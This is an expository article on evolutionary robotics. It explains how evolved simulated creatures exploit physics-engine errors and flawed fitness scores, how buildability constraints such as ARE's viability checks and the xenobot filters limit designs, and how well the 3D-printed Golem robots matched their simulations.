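# Buildability Constraints on Evolved Robot Bodies

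## How are robot bodies evolved, and why do simulated creatures exploit physics errors?

Evolutionary robotics is the automatic design of robots by repeated variation and selection. A computer program keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one on a task such as crossing a floor, discards the poor ones and replaces them with altered copies of the good ones. In some projects, an engineer supplies the body and the program evolves only the controller, the software that drives the motors. In others, the program also evolves the morphology, the robot's shape, parts, joints, materials and actuator placement.

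Building thousands of candidate robots would cost far too much, so nearly all scoring happens in a physics simulator. Every simulator contains errors, and since the early 1990s, searches that keep the highest-scoring designs have tended to keep ones that benefit from them. Such a design, called a simulator exploit, scores well because the simulated physics is wrong, but it would fail in reality. One remedy is a better simulator. Another is a buildability constraint, which allows only bodies that a stated fabrication or assembly process can produce, such as those made of printable bars and joints, standard motorised modules, or cubes on a lattice.

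### The evolutionary loop

Much of this work descends from Karl Sims, who in 1994 published simulated creatures made of jointed blocks that swam, walked and jumped. Taylor and Massey rebuilt his system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000, as they describe in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*.

Each creature starts as an encoding, which consists of a data structure that evolution mutates and a rule that turns it into a body and controller. Sims's encoding was a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node describes one rigid part, including its dimensions and the type of joint that connects it to its parent. Each arrow sets where the next part attaches. An arrow that loops back to its own node produces a chain of similar segments, and two arrows to the same node produce a pair of matching limbs. Each node also contains a smaller graph for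 the controller, which turns sensor readings into commands for the joints, so a duplicated leg comes with its own copy of the circuit that moves it.

Taylor and Massey began with 300 random graphs. The program grew each one into a body, placed it in a simulated sea or on simulated land, and ran the physics for 10 to 50 seconds of simulated time. It then selected creatures using a fitness function, which scored them on some measure of distance moved. The best 20% passed unchanged into the next generation. To fill the remaining places, the program drew two creatures at random and took the fitter as a parent nine times out of ten. Some children were copies of one parent, while others combined two parents, either by taking some nodes from each or by grafting a piece of one graph onto the other. The program then made an average of two random mutations to each child, such as lengthening a part,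 changing a joint's type, or pointing an arrow somewhere new.

A run tested as many as 24,000 designs over 50 to 100 generations, which took four to eight hours of computing. Nobody watches that many creatures, and the program uses only their scores to choose which ones reproduce.

Evolving the body and controller together lets each adapt to the other. A gait suits a particular set of limbs, so a controller tuned for four short legs is useless on a snake. If an engineer fixes the body first, the search can only find the best way to move that body, which may be a poor one for the task. But when both evolve, a mutation that improves the body can spoil its match with the controller and lower the score. Some later systems therefore give each new body a period of learning before scoring it.

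Evolving a robot's body along with its controller also gives the search more ways to exploit errors in the simulated physics. It can adjust lengths, masses and corners to suit an error, instead of only the motion, as with a fixed body.

### Where simulated physics goes wrong

A simulator advances the world in short steps. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three routines: one for the motion of jointed bodies without contact, one for finding contacts, and one for computing the contact forces. Each step ends by updating velocities and positions. Errors enter at several of these points, mostly from approximations engineers chose to save computing time.

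**The time step.** Real motion is continuous, while a simulator treats acceleration as constant over a step of length $\Delta t$. The crudest scheme, the simple Euler method, finds the new position from the old velocity and the new velocity from the old acceleration. A mass on a spring shows what follows. Under this method every step multiplies the mass's energy by

$$1 + (\omega \Delta t)^2,$$

where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of oscillations per second. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a mass that oscillates once a second gains about 0.4% in energy at each step. A mass that oscillates ten times a second gains about 39%. Nothing in the simulated world supplies that energy, and the gain rises with the square of the speed of the oscillation.

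Most current simulators use a variant that computes the new velocity first, then uses it to find the new position. On the same spring, this variant does not accumulate energy as long as the step is short compared with the oscillation. Shorter steps generally help, but they require more computing, so there is always a reason to lengthen them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a 2026 review of robot hands and simulators, quotes an early comparison of physics engines, which found that engines run with steps too long to be stable "effectively simulate a different physics model".

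Taylor and Massey met this problem at a step of 0.05 seconds. Some of their creatures moved so violently that numerical errors accumulated until the body exploded, its parts flying off in random directions. They had to count the engine's warnings and abort any creature that produced too many. (Thomas Ray, who was breeding creatures for their looks on the same engine, went the other way and deliberately selected some whose parts flew apart and came back together.)

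**Collision detection.** For each pair of bodies that touch or nearly touch, the simulator needs a contact point on each surface, the direction of the contact force, and the signed distance between the bodies, which is negative when they overlap. These are hard to compute correctly, particularly near sharp edges, and even a perfect solver for the contact forces cannot correct a wrong contact point. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison by Kenny Erleben in which none of eight methods gave correct contact information in every test.

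When a simulator checks for contact only at intervals, a fast-moving part can already be inside the floor by the next check. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues explain in *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) that such simulators cannot avoid these overlaps without a lot of extra computation. A common remedy, the Baumgarte correction, adds a separating speed proportional to the depth of the overlap. If it clears a one-millimetre overlap in a single one-millisecond step, the separating speed is one metre per second, enough to throw a free body about five centimetres into the air without any work by a motor. Other simulators treat contact as a stiff spring, which takes little computation but, as *CLASH* (2026) notes, lets bodies sink into each other in ways that real ones do not.

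**Friction.** Coulomb's law, the standard model of dry friction, limits the sideways force at a contact to a fixed multiple of the force pressing the surfaces together:

$$\|\lambda_T\| \le \mu \lambda_N.$$

Here $\lambda_N$ is the pressing force, $\lambda_T$ the friction force and $\mu$ the friction coefficient. The foot sticks while the friction force is below the limit and slides when it reaches the limit, with friction opposing the sliding. In three dimensions, the permitted forces fill a cone. Many engines replace the cone with a four-sided pyramid because the equations are easier to solve. In the version that Le Lidec and colleagues describe, a foot can get up to 41% more grip along a diagonal than along an axis. Other engines keep the round cone but let a sliding contact exert force across a small gap, equal to $\Delta t\,\mu$ times the sliding speed. At one metre per second, with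 a friction coefficient of 0.5 and time steps of a hundredth of a second, the gap is five millimetres. The gap hardly matters to a large walking machine, but a small crawler that lifts its feet by a few millimetres may depend on it entirely.

### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between a design's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour once built. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, use a finer vocabulary. They reserve "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulated and real environments, and use "performance gap" for the resulting difference in one controller's score:

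$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{real}}|,$$

where $J$ is the expected score in each environment. A mismatch in the physics need not ruin a robot. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a controller can still transfer if it tolerates the differences.

Selection widens the gap between simulated and real performance beyond what the simulator's average accuracy would suggest. A design's simulated score is its real performance plus the simulator's error, so picking the highest of 24,000 scores selects partly for real ability and partly for a large error in the design's favour. Offspring inherit the body and motion that triggered the error, and later mutations can increase the advantage it gives. A simulator that is accurate for ordinary walking may therefore still greatly overestimate the winning creature's performance.

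### Creatures of the 1990s and 2000s

Early cases of simulated creatures exploiting physics errors circulated for years mainly as stories among researchers, until *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected first-hand accounts from contributors including Sims. Sims's web page on his project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, also has a reel of "bloopers" in which creatures cheat in unexpected ways.

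Sims first used the simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. When he selected for swimming, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The integration errors accumulated, and the creatures shot through the water faster than their muscles could have moved them. As in the spring calculation, the method adds more energy when motion is faster. The system Sims published in 1994 used a more accurate scheme that estimates its own error and shortens the step when necessary.

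Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different fault. If a creature struck two of its parts together at the corners in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. After Sims patched the bugs, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Soft robots made of cubes later exploited a related fault to vibrate across the ground.

Correcting one physics error does not always prevent evolution from exploiting another. Lehman and colleagues describe a project outside robotics in which William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next run produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

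Sims scored each land creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping that legs or snake-like crawling would evolve. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further. A uniform tower that topples about its base moves its centre of mass sideways by half its height, so a ten-metre tower averages half a metre per second without any working joints, and a taller one scores higher. Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse and settle before scoring began.

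Peter Krčah ran into the same difficulty in the 2000s when he evolved creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced motionless towers, whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, achieved by creatures made of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, toppled head first, and swung the foot high into the air as they fell, which gave them a high score although they had barely jumped.

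A small change to the scoring rule, measuring the height of whichever part is lowest at each moment, would have prevented this exploit. The somersaulting pole would score almost nothing, because some part of it is always near the ground.

Taylor and Massey saw milder versions in their own runs. Some of their swimmers gave one strong push and then drifted. Others started folded up and slowly opened out in one direction, which counted as distance travelled because it moved the centre of mass. They tried several other fitness measures and concluded that there often seemed to be a way to score well without the behaviour they wanted.

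### Three different failures

These creatures reflect two problems with different remedies. The twitching swimmers and the corner-striking jumpers exploit errors in the simulator, and accurate physics removes them. The towers and the pole move as real objects would, but the fitness function rewards the wrong thing, so that function needs to change.

The falling tower is the clearest case. A carpenter could easily build it, and it would fall over in reality much as it did in simulation, so its reality gap is close to zero. A better simulator would reproduce the fall more accurately, and a buildability rule would allow the tower. A size limit, such as the height of a printer's build chamber, would make the tower shorter, but toppling would keep its advantage over crawling. Only changing the score or the test conditions would solve the problem.

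In the third failure, nobody can build the body, even though the physics and the score may both be sound. The joints of Sims's creatures exerted torque, but no part of the body held a motor, a gearbox or a battery. Lehman and colleagues give a more extreme example from optics. A lens system evolved by Christian Gagné and colleagues outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two and met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues class this as a misspecified fitness function, and a penalty on thickness would indeed have prevented it. For robot bodies, it is more useful to treat this failure separately, because a designer can also prevent it by choosing an encoding that excludes shapes that cannot be built.

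| Case | Failure | Would accurate physics remove it? | Would a buildability rule remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Simulator exploit | Yes | Only if the rule also limits joint speed |
| Sims's corner-striking jumpers | Simulator exploit | Yes | Not reliably: jointed blocks are easy to make |
| Sims's falling towers | Wrong fitness function | No | No |
| Krčah's pole "jumpers" | Wrong fitness function | No | No |
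| Gagné's 20-metre lens | Body nobody can make | No | Yes |

In recent work on robot learning, *Physical AI* (2026) similarly separates the first two failures into a dynamics gap, where the simulated physics is wrong, and an objective gap, where the simulation's measure of success does not match real success. Its example of an objective gap is a test that credits a robot for inserting a part to the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. The two gaps need different fixes, so researchers have to identify which one they have before trying to fix it.

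Requiring bodies to be buildable does not always prevent physics exploits, as the jumpers' row in the table shows. The jumpers were pairs of hinged blocks, which would pass almost any fabrication rule, but they exploited how the simulator handled the blocks' corners. A rule about bodies stops an exploit only when the exploit needs a body or motor that the rule forbids. In 1994, Sims nevertheless suggested future work on a genetic language that could describe only creatures people could build as robots. The Golem project implemented this idea in hardware six years later.

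## What makes an evolved body buildable, and where can the rule be applied?

Sims's idea of a genetic language for buildable creatures leaves open who or what builds them. Whether a shape can be built depends on the process. A desktop 3D printer can make a bracket with a curved internal channel that no drill can cut, but it cannot make the two-metre beam that a carpenter can saw. A body is therefore buildable relative to a stated process if that process, with its available materials and components, can turn the body's description into a complete, working robot. A new printer or a stronger battery changes which bodies are buildable.

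An encoding can generate a set of bodies $X$, of which a subset $B$ can be built. In *Practical hardware for evolvable robots*, Angus, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) call these the "evolvable" and "viable" phenotype spaces, where a phenotype is the body that results from a genetic description. They distinguish the difference between the two sets from the reality gap. A better simulator can shrink the reality gap, but it cannot add bodies to $B$, because simulating an unprintable leg perfectly does not make it printable.

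### What a fabrication process rules out

Angus and colleagues worked on Autonomous Robot Evolution (ARE), a British and Dutch project that set out to manufacture evolved robots without manual work. A 3D printer makes a plastic skeleton in the evolved shape. A robot arm then inserts a "head" containing the computer and battery, clips on ready-made "organs" (wheels, sensors, powered joints and passive castors), and plugs a cable from each powered organ into the head.

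In *The ARE Robot Fabricator*, Hale, Buchanan and colleagues (2019) put each design through a viability test with six checks before sending it to this production line. Each printed piece had to fit the printer, and the whole robot had to fit the assembly area. No two organs could overlap, and the plastic could not have overhangs that needed support. The arm had to be able to reach every attachment point and cable socket, and the store had to hold enough organs.

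These checks leave little room for evolution to add to the body. The print bed is 280 mm square, and the head's standard base takes up about 130 mm of that in each direction. Anything new at floor level must fit in a margin about 75 mm wide, and each organ's mounting point uses 20 by 38 mm of it. The printer builds upwards in layers, so a surface that leans out at less than 45° to the horizontal needs scaffolding underneath, which somebody would have to cut away by hand.

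The first layer is printed on a flat plate, so every ARE robot has a flat underside. Angus and colleagues consider this worse than a simple loss of volume, because the underside determines ground clearance and could otherwise evolve features that help the robot over obstacles. Printing the skeleton upside down might have solved the problem, but the head has to drop into a cavity that is open at the top.

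A printable shape may still be impossible to assemble. The arm lowers the head and organs from above, so the space over each must stay clear, and an organ attached earlier can block the path of the next. Simulated bodies appear already assembled, and their parts can even overlap. When Hale and colleagues switched the viability test off, evolution produced one robot with overlapping organs, another with more organs than the store held, and another too big for the printer. None of the six checks covers a limb that clears the body at rest but hits it when it swings.

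The body also has to hold together under load. Collins and Howard (2018), in *Towards the Targeted Environment-Specific Evolution of Robot Components*, evolved the lower leg of an existing six-legged robot. Before simulating a leg's stride, their program ran a finite element analysis, which divides a part into small pieces and calculates the stress in each. It rejected any leg that would break into separate top and bottom parts.

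Motors bring further limits. A real motor draws current through a cable, and the cable's resistance lowers the voltage at the far end. In the ARE robots each cable has a resistance of about one ohm, and the system can afford to lose about two volts before the small controller inside an organ resets. In a limb with two joints, the outer joint plugs into the inner one, so its current passes through both cables. The currents of the inner and outer joints, $I_1$ and $I_2$ in amps, therefore have to satisfy

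$$I_1 + 2I_2 \le 2.$$

Angus and colleagues could cap each joint's current between about 0.33 and 1.25 amps. If the inner joint gets the full 1.25 amps, the outer one can have only 0.37. A third joint would add $3I_3$ to the sum, and three joints at their weakest setting would use almost the whole allowance, so the project limited limbs to two joints. The head has eight sockets, but each pair shares two amps and a leg strong enough to carry weight needs more than one amp, so a robot can walk on four legs at most.

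A robot that breaks these electrical rules can still look finished when it leaves the production line, but its controllers would reset whenever the motors strained, so nobody could test it reliably. Angus and colleagues therefore count it as unviable, and it makes sense to leave it out of $B$.

Wiring also takes up space. Each ARE organ stores its own coiled cable in a cavity, which is one reason the organs are bulky. Air-driven robots need tubing instead. *Design for an Increasingly Protean Machine* (Kriegman, 2020) describes a soft robot made from 140 inflatable silicone cubes, each with a hole punched in it for an air tube. A simulator can inflate a cube by changing one number, without leaving room for the tubes.

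### Building the rule into the parts

The surest way to keep evolution inside $B$ is to make $X$ and $B$ the same set. Examples of this approach include the Golem project's printable bars and joints, and standard modules that dock with one another.

*Exploring Mechanically Self-Reconfiguring Robots for Autonomous Design* (Nygaard, Martin and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme case, a four-legged robot with motorised legs that lengthen and shorten. Evolution sets the lengths of the two lower leg segments along with the gait. The robot already has the hardware for every candidate body, so it adjusts itself in seconds and walks across a real floor. Eight generations of eight candidates take about 90 minutes. Working without simulation avoids the reality gap, but evolution can only produce versions of one quadruped.

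Collins and Howard evolved a smaller part of the robot, the leg, but allowed its shape to vary more freely. A set of curves defines the shape on a grid of 5 mm cubes, and the program saves it as a 3D-printable file. The printed leg bolts to the robot with a standard bracket. The simulated motors have the same range and torque limits as the real ones. The rest of the robot, including its control software, stays as its engineers designed it.

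Another option is for the genome to encode the assembly process instead of the finished shape. Angus and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Luzius Brodbeck and colleagues, in which each genome listed the steps for a robot arm to glue cubes together. Of 500 robots, 96% were feasible. But the robots were very simple. *Bootstrapping Artificial Evolution to Design Robots for Autonomous Fabrication* (Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues, 2020) describes them as stacks of three to five cubes without sensors. Angus and colleagues see a general trade-off, with feasibility becoming harder to guarantee as robots become more complex.

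### Checking bodies during the search

If the encoding can produce unbuildable bodies, the program can test each new body as it appears. Hale and colleagues gave every robot that failed the viability test a fitness of zero. This is easy to program and wastes no plastic, but it can damage the search. Angus and colleagues report that the test eliminated large proportions of the evolved robots. Family lines ended whenever a mutation produced something unbuildable, and the few remaining lines took over the population.

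The underlying difficulty is that $B$ is fragmented. Two good buildable designs may have only unbuildable intermediates between them, such as one with a half-grown limb that blocks the robot arm. Hale and colleagues suggest keeping failed designs in the population with a low score, so that their descendants might reach other buildable designs. Buchanan and colleagues reject this for a system that has to manufacture its candidates, because it cannot make the failed designs. The objection is weaker when the whole search runs in simulation, where an unbuildable ancestor uses only computing time.

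A gentler method is to repair the body. Buchanan and colleagues' program removes any organ that collides with another part, points its clip downwards or lies out of the arm's reach, and keeps the rest of the robot. Fewer family lines die out, so the population stays more varied. But the repaired body matches its genes less closely. According to Angus and colleagues, a small mutation may change nothing, because the repair undoes it, or may change the body drastically. That makes it hard to improve a robot that is already good.

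Repair rules can also push evolution towards one kind of body. The ARE team's program added a ring of plastic around every robot's head, whatever the genes specified, to guarantee somewhere to attach organs. The print bed had little room for anything else, so a large share of the evolved robots were flat rings. One of the rare exceptions had a wedge-shaped body that slid around the corners of obstacles without having to sense them.

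Buchanan and colleagues tried to restore some variety by choosing the starting population more carefully. They generated 30,000 bodies with a search that rewards a design for differing from earlier ones, whatever its performance. They then chose 100 dissimilar robots from those with at least one sensor and one motor. Each robot had up to 1,000 attempts to learn to reach a target. In an empty arena, a median of seven robots succeeded, compared with four from a pool of randomly generated bodies. The advantage was smaller in two arenas with walls, where the medians were 4 against 3.5 in one and 2 against 1 in the other.

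### Filtering afterwards: the xenobots

The remaining option is to let evolution run freely and check only the final bodies for buildability. The search can then pass through unbuildable bodies to reach buildable ones, but it may not produce any that can be built.

*A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2020) took this approach with xenobots, living machines less than a millimetre across made from frog skin and heart cells. In simulation, each body was an arrangement of voxels on a grid of 8 by 8 by 7, some passive like skin and some contracting like heart muscle. The team ran evolution 100 times from different random starts, kept the fastest design from each run, and applied two filters to these 100 designs.

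The robustness filter tested behaviour by making 20 copies of each champion, randomly shifting the timing of the muscle contractions in each copy, and ranking the champions by how fast they still moved. Noise tests like this are a way to look for designs that will transfer to reality.

The build filter then checked the champions in order of rank against three conditions, which Kriegman's thesis sets out in detail. The top and bottom layers each had to consist of a single tissue, because the team stacked tissue in layers. Gaps in the body had to be at least two voxels wide, because living tissue closes gaps narrower than about 100 micrometres. Muscle could make up no more than half of the body.

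The 14 highest-ranked champions all failed the build filter. The fifteenth, from run 52, passed, and the team built it. Twelve of the 14 broke the muscle limit, and three of those, including the second-ranked design, broke no other condition. The muscle limit has little to do with whether anyone can assemble the tissue. Kriegman and colleagues set it to leave room for other types of cell in future xenobots, and because muscle uses more energy and so shortens the organism's life. The second-ranked design belonged to $B$ if judged only by what the process could make. The filter combined the limits of the process with the designers' preferences, so its rejections overstate how much buildability alone restricted the choice of design.

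A third filter came after construction, when the team compared the organisms' movement with the prediction. The first round of simulations modeled dry land and let evolution tune the timing of every muscle voxel. Its champions bounded along, touching the ground for an average of only 52.7% of the gait cycle, but the real organisms never left the bottom of the dish. Rules about layers and gaps could not have corrected this, so the team changed the simulation. They added buoyancy and drag, slowed the contractions from five per second to two, and made their timing random. The new champions touched the ground 93.3% of the time.

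Run 52 came from this second round. The team built six organisms to its design and compared their headings with the predicted one. With four possible directions, random movement would match the prediction a quarter of the time. Five of the six organisms matched it, and the sixth barely moved. The organisms travelled much less when turned upside down, as the simulation had predicted. This is good evidence that the direction of movement transferred from simulation to real organisms for this one design. The test did not compare simulated and real speeds, and there was reason to expect a difference because the simulated muscle expanded as well as contracted, while heart tissue can only contract.

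### Buildable bodies can still be exploits

The two xenobot filters deal with different properties of a design, and the difference is easier to see in symbols. Let $f_{\text{sim}}(x)$ be the score of body $x$, with its controller, in simulation, and $f_{\text{real}}(x)$ its score in reality. The gap is

$$g(x) = f_{\text{sim}}(x) - f_{\text{real}}(x).$$

The gap $g$ is signed, unlike the performance gap of Aljalbout and colleagues, because a simulator exploit is a design with a large positive $g$. For a body outside $B$, $f_{\text{real}}$ is the score it would get if some other process could make it.

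The build filter tests whether $x$ is in $B$, while the robustness filter indirectly tests for a small $g(x)$. Passing one does not imply passing the other. An ARE robot that stays within its power budget is buildable, but its voltage still sags when the motors work hard. This changes how the motors and some sensors behave, and Angus and colleagues think these changes would be difficult to simulate accurately.

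A body rule sometimes removes an exploit. The robot with overlapping organs, which evolved without the viability test, scored highly because of a bug in the simulator, and the test would have rejected it. Hale and colleagues point out that the test was not meant to catch such bugs.

An invented example with four bodies separates the effects of the two remedies:

| Body | Simulated score | Real score | Gap $g$ | Buildable? |
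|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | 85 | No |
| B1 | 80 | 10 | 70 | Yes |
| C | 50 | 48 | 2 | Yes |
| D | 60 | 58 | 2 | No |

With neither remedy, evolution selects A, which has the highest simulated score but can't be built and would hardly move if it were. With only the body rule, which excludes A and D, evolution selects B1. The team can build B1, but it scores 10 instead of the expected 80. With only a perfect simulator, every body gets its real score and evolution selects D, which would work well but can't be made with the available process. With both remedies, evolution selects C, which the team can build and which scores 48.

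It also matters when the team applies the body rule. A filter at the end rejects A, which leaves nothing to build if evolution returns only its single winner. If evolution returns a ranked list, the team can move down to B1. Having 100 champions helped Kriegman and colleagues for this reason, because the first 14 failed.

C can win even if the simulator is imperfect. Once the body rule has excluded A and D, C only has to beat B1, whose simulated score must fall below 50. This requires the simulator's error on B1 to shrink from 70 points to less than 40. Without the body rule, even a simulator with no error would select D over C.

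Losing D is the price of the body rule. In general, that price is the difference between the best real score among all bodies and the best among buildable ones:

$$\max_{x \in X} f_{\text{real}}(x) - \max_{x \in B} f_{\text{real}}(x).$$

Here it is $58 - 48 = 10$ points. Improving the simulator cannot recover them, but a fabrication process that could make D would.

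## What did the Golem project build, and how well did its robots transfer?

The group that turned Sims's idea into hardware started with objects that could not move by themselves. In the late 1990s, Funes and Pollack, at Brandeis University, evolved LEGO structures, including a bridge, a table and a crane arm. Funes (2007) recalls that the project needed a language for describing bodies that have real-world counterparts and a way to build them. LEGO bricks were cheap and easy to find, and a purpose-built simulator could calculate the load gravity would put on them.

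The program stored each structure as a nested expression that evolution could mutate or recombine with another. A structure joined the population only if it was stable in simulation. At the end of a run, the program printed a schematic, and a person assembled the bricks. The team designed the crane's rotating base and gave it to the program as a set of constraints, and the program evolved the arm. A video on *Computer Evolution of Buildable Objects*, a web page by Pollack's research group, the DEMO Lab, shows the finished crane lifting a half-kilogram roll of solder.

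A crane arm is easy to transfer because it works if its joints hold, and a simulator can predict that correctly even if it is somewhat wrong about the forces. A crawling robot is harder to predict because small errors add up with each step.

Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, used software called GOLEM (Genetically Organized Lifelike Electro Mechanics) to evolve the bodies and controllers of crawling robots together in simulation. A 3D printer then made three of the bodies. Lipson and Pollack believed they were the first to connect an artificial evolution system to an automatic construction process. *Three Generations of Automatically Designed Robots* (Pollack, Lipson and colleagues, 2001) places Golem between the group's earlier LEGO structures and its later modular robots.

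### Bars, joints and neurons

A Golem body consists of straight bars that meet at ball joints, which let them swing in any direction. Some bars are linear actuators, which a motor lengthens and shortens. These few parts can form both rigid and moving structures. Three bars joined in a triangle are rigid. Two triangles that share a bar can fold about it like a hinge. A sixth bar between their free corners completes a tetrahedron and fixes the angle. If the sixth bar is an actuator, it opens and closes the hinge.

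The controller was a network of artificial neurons. Any neuron could send signals to any other, and the output of a neuron attached to a bar set that bar's length. The robots had no sensors, so they could only repeat a pattern of movement and could not react to the floor.

The encoding is a plain list of numbers in four groups:

- **Vertices**, each with a position in space.
- **Bars**, each with the two vertices it joins, its relaxed length and its stiffness.
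- **Neurons**, each with a threshold and the strength of its connection to every neuron.
- **Actuators**, each with the bar it moves, the neuron that drives it and the range of lengths it can reach.

A bar can connect any two vertices, so bodies can contain closed loops such as triangles. In Sims's creatures, each part was attached to a single parent part, so limbs could branch but not rejoin.

Lipson and Pollack chose such simple parts because, they argued, more elementary parts carry fewer of the designer's assumptions into the result and allow more kinds of body. At the theoretical extreme, evolution would arrange single atoms, with the laws of physics as the only constraint. Earlier projects had used higher-level parts or tree-shaped bodies, which led to acceptable designs sooner but, in Lipson and Pollack's view, excluded much of the design space. Those projects had also ignored whether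 anyone could manufacture the results.

The experiment used only one set of parts, so it does not test this argument. The choice of parts also involved assumptions. None of the parts can spin continuously, so evolution could not produce wheels or propellers, and the engineers had to design a printable ball joint and a motor mount before either could appear in an evolved robot.

### Evolution from an empty body

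Each run started with 200 robots that had no bars and no neurons. The program repeatedly picked a parent, with a probability proportional to its fitness, then mutated a copy of it and put the copy in the place of a randomly chosen robot. The program drew each type of mutation independently and always applied at least one:

| Mutation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Slightly change a bar's length or the strength of a neural connection | 0.10 |
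| Split a vertex in two and add a small bar, or split a bar in two and add a vertex | 0.03 |
| Attach a neuron to a bar, or detach it | 0.03 |
| Add or remove a small dangling bar or an unconnected neuron | 0.01 |

If the program draws each row once per offspring, about three in five mutations are small adjustments, and the rest change the structure. Unlike Taylor and Massey's system, Golem did not combine two parents.

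Fitness was the straight-line distance that the robot's centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural network. An empty robot scores zero, as does one with bars but no working controller. To move, a robot needs a bar, some neurons that produce a changing signal, and a connection between them. Without sensors, the change has to come from within the network, for instance from two neurons connected in a loop. Several tens of generations usually passed before anything moved, and until then there were almost no differences in fitness for selection to act on.

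Runs lasted 300 to 600 generations, or roughly 100,000 evaluations. The resulting machines typically had about 20 parts, some of them redundant. Lipson and Pollack suggest that spare parts may make a mutation less likely to ruin a robot. They also found that moderate changes to bar lengths did little harm to the successful designs. Some robots were symmetrical, although no rule in the program favored symmetry. A symmetrical robot is more likely to travel in a straight line and so cover a greater net distance.

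Runs on a 16-processor computer also favoured simple robots because they took less time to simulate and so reproduced more often. Lipson and Pollack pointed out that producing each generation as a batch would avoid this bias.

### A simulator without momentum

Golem's simulator was quasi-static, which means that it treated every moment of a motion as statically balanced. It never calculated acceleration. For each frame it looked for the position in which the robot would rest, by minimising an energy with three components:

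$$E = E_{\text{elastic}} + E_{\text{gravity}} + E_{\text{penetration}}.$$

The first term rises when bars stretch or compress, the second when parts are higher off the ground, and the third when bodies overlap each other or the floor. The program repeatedly moved each vertex slightly in the direction that reduced $E$ until the robot settled. The controller then changed the actuator lengths by no more than a centimetre at a time, and the program found the new resting position after each change. The simulator also modelled static friction, which keeps a foot from starting to slide.

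A robot cannot jump in such a world, because a robot in mid-air is not in balance and its lowest-energy position is on the floor. A robot that pushed off hard would score no better than one that stood up slowly.

The same limit on motion blocks the exploits used by Sims's twitching swimmers and corner-striking jumpers, because the Golem simulator stored no speeds. An overlap between two bars might shift them by mistake but could not launch them. The limit would work equally well for bodies that nobody could build.

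Lipson and Pollack took the material constants from the printer's plastic: a stiffness (elastic modulus) of 0.896 gigapascals, a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a yield stress of 19 megapascals, beyond which the plastic deforms permanently. Dividing the yield stress by the stiffness shows that a bar can stretch by about 2% before that happens.

They added noise to the simulation because the program might otherwise leave a bar balanced exactly on its end, where a small random push would topple it. They also meant the noise to cover differences between the simulation and reality, since a gait that depends on one exact position is unlikely to score well when positions vary.

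### From points and lines to plastic

An evolved body existed only as points and lines. A program turned it into a solid model by placing a ready-made bar, ball joint or motor mount wherever the design needed one. A commercial 3D printer then built the whole body from layers of melted plastic, already assembled, with each ball inside its socket. Thin plastic supports held the moving parts in place during printing and snapped off when the robot first moved. The three robots took 22, 12 and 18 hours to print.

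After the automatic printing, someone snapped in standard stepper motors, and a microcontroller ran the evolved network. Lipson and Pollack write that the only other human work was telling the simulation what could be manufactured. Lipson, Bongard and colleagues later wrote in *Evolutionary Robotics for Legged Machines* (2006) that people also inserted the wires, logic and batteries. People chose which of the winning designs to print, too.

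The physical robots were smaller than the simulated ones, so Lipson and Pollack scaled up the measured distances before comparing them with the simulation. Their figures imply that they printed the three robots at about 91%, 80% and 64% of their simulated size.

### How far the robots travelled

The robot called the tetrahedron opens and closes like a hinge and moves forward by pushing its central bar against the floor. The arrow is symmetrical and has seven neurons. Its two side limbs push together while its central body retracts, and then the movements reverse, a pattern Lipson and Pollack call anti-phase motion. The pusher has a raised body with an actuator that presses down on the floor and shoves the robot along. A few spare bars drag behind and perhaps steady it. Lipson and Pollack use the word "ratcheting" for the tetrahedron in one place and for the pusher in another, and both robots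 do advance in repeated small pushes.

The distances cover 12 cycles of the neural network:

| Robot | Simulated distance (cm) | Physical distance, corrected for scale (cm) | Physical distance as measured (cm) | Corrected distance as a share of simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | 35 | 99.7% |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 18 | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 15 | 27% |

All three physical robots crawled in the way they had evolved to, an achievement for bodies that no engineer had designed and controllers that nobody had retuned. Lipson and Pollack write that the machines "faithfully reproduced their virtual ancestors' behaviour in reality". This is fair for how the robots moved, but only one robot matched its simulation in distance. The arrow covered less than two-fifths of its predicted distance, and the pusher little more than a quarter.

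Taylor and Massey wrote that the robots' behaviour was qualitatively similar to the simulation, and attributed the quantitative differences largely to the simplified physics. News coverage a few months earlier had made the match sound closer than it was. In September 2000, HPCwire reported, citing Pollack, that the robots crawled across a tabletop exactly as the computer had bred them to do.

The simulator also ranked the robots badly. It put the pusher first and the tetrahedron last, but the tetrahedron went farthest in reality, with or without the correction for scale. A team with time to print only one robot would naturally have chosen the pusher, which went 61% as far as the tetrahedron.

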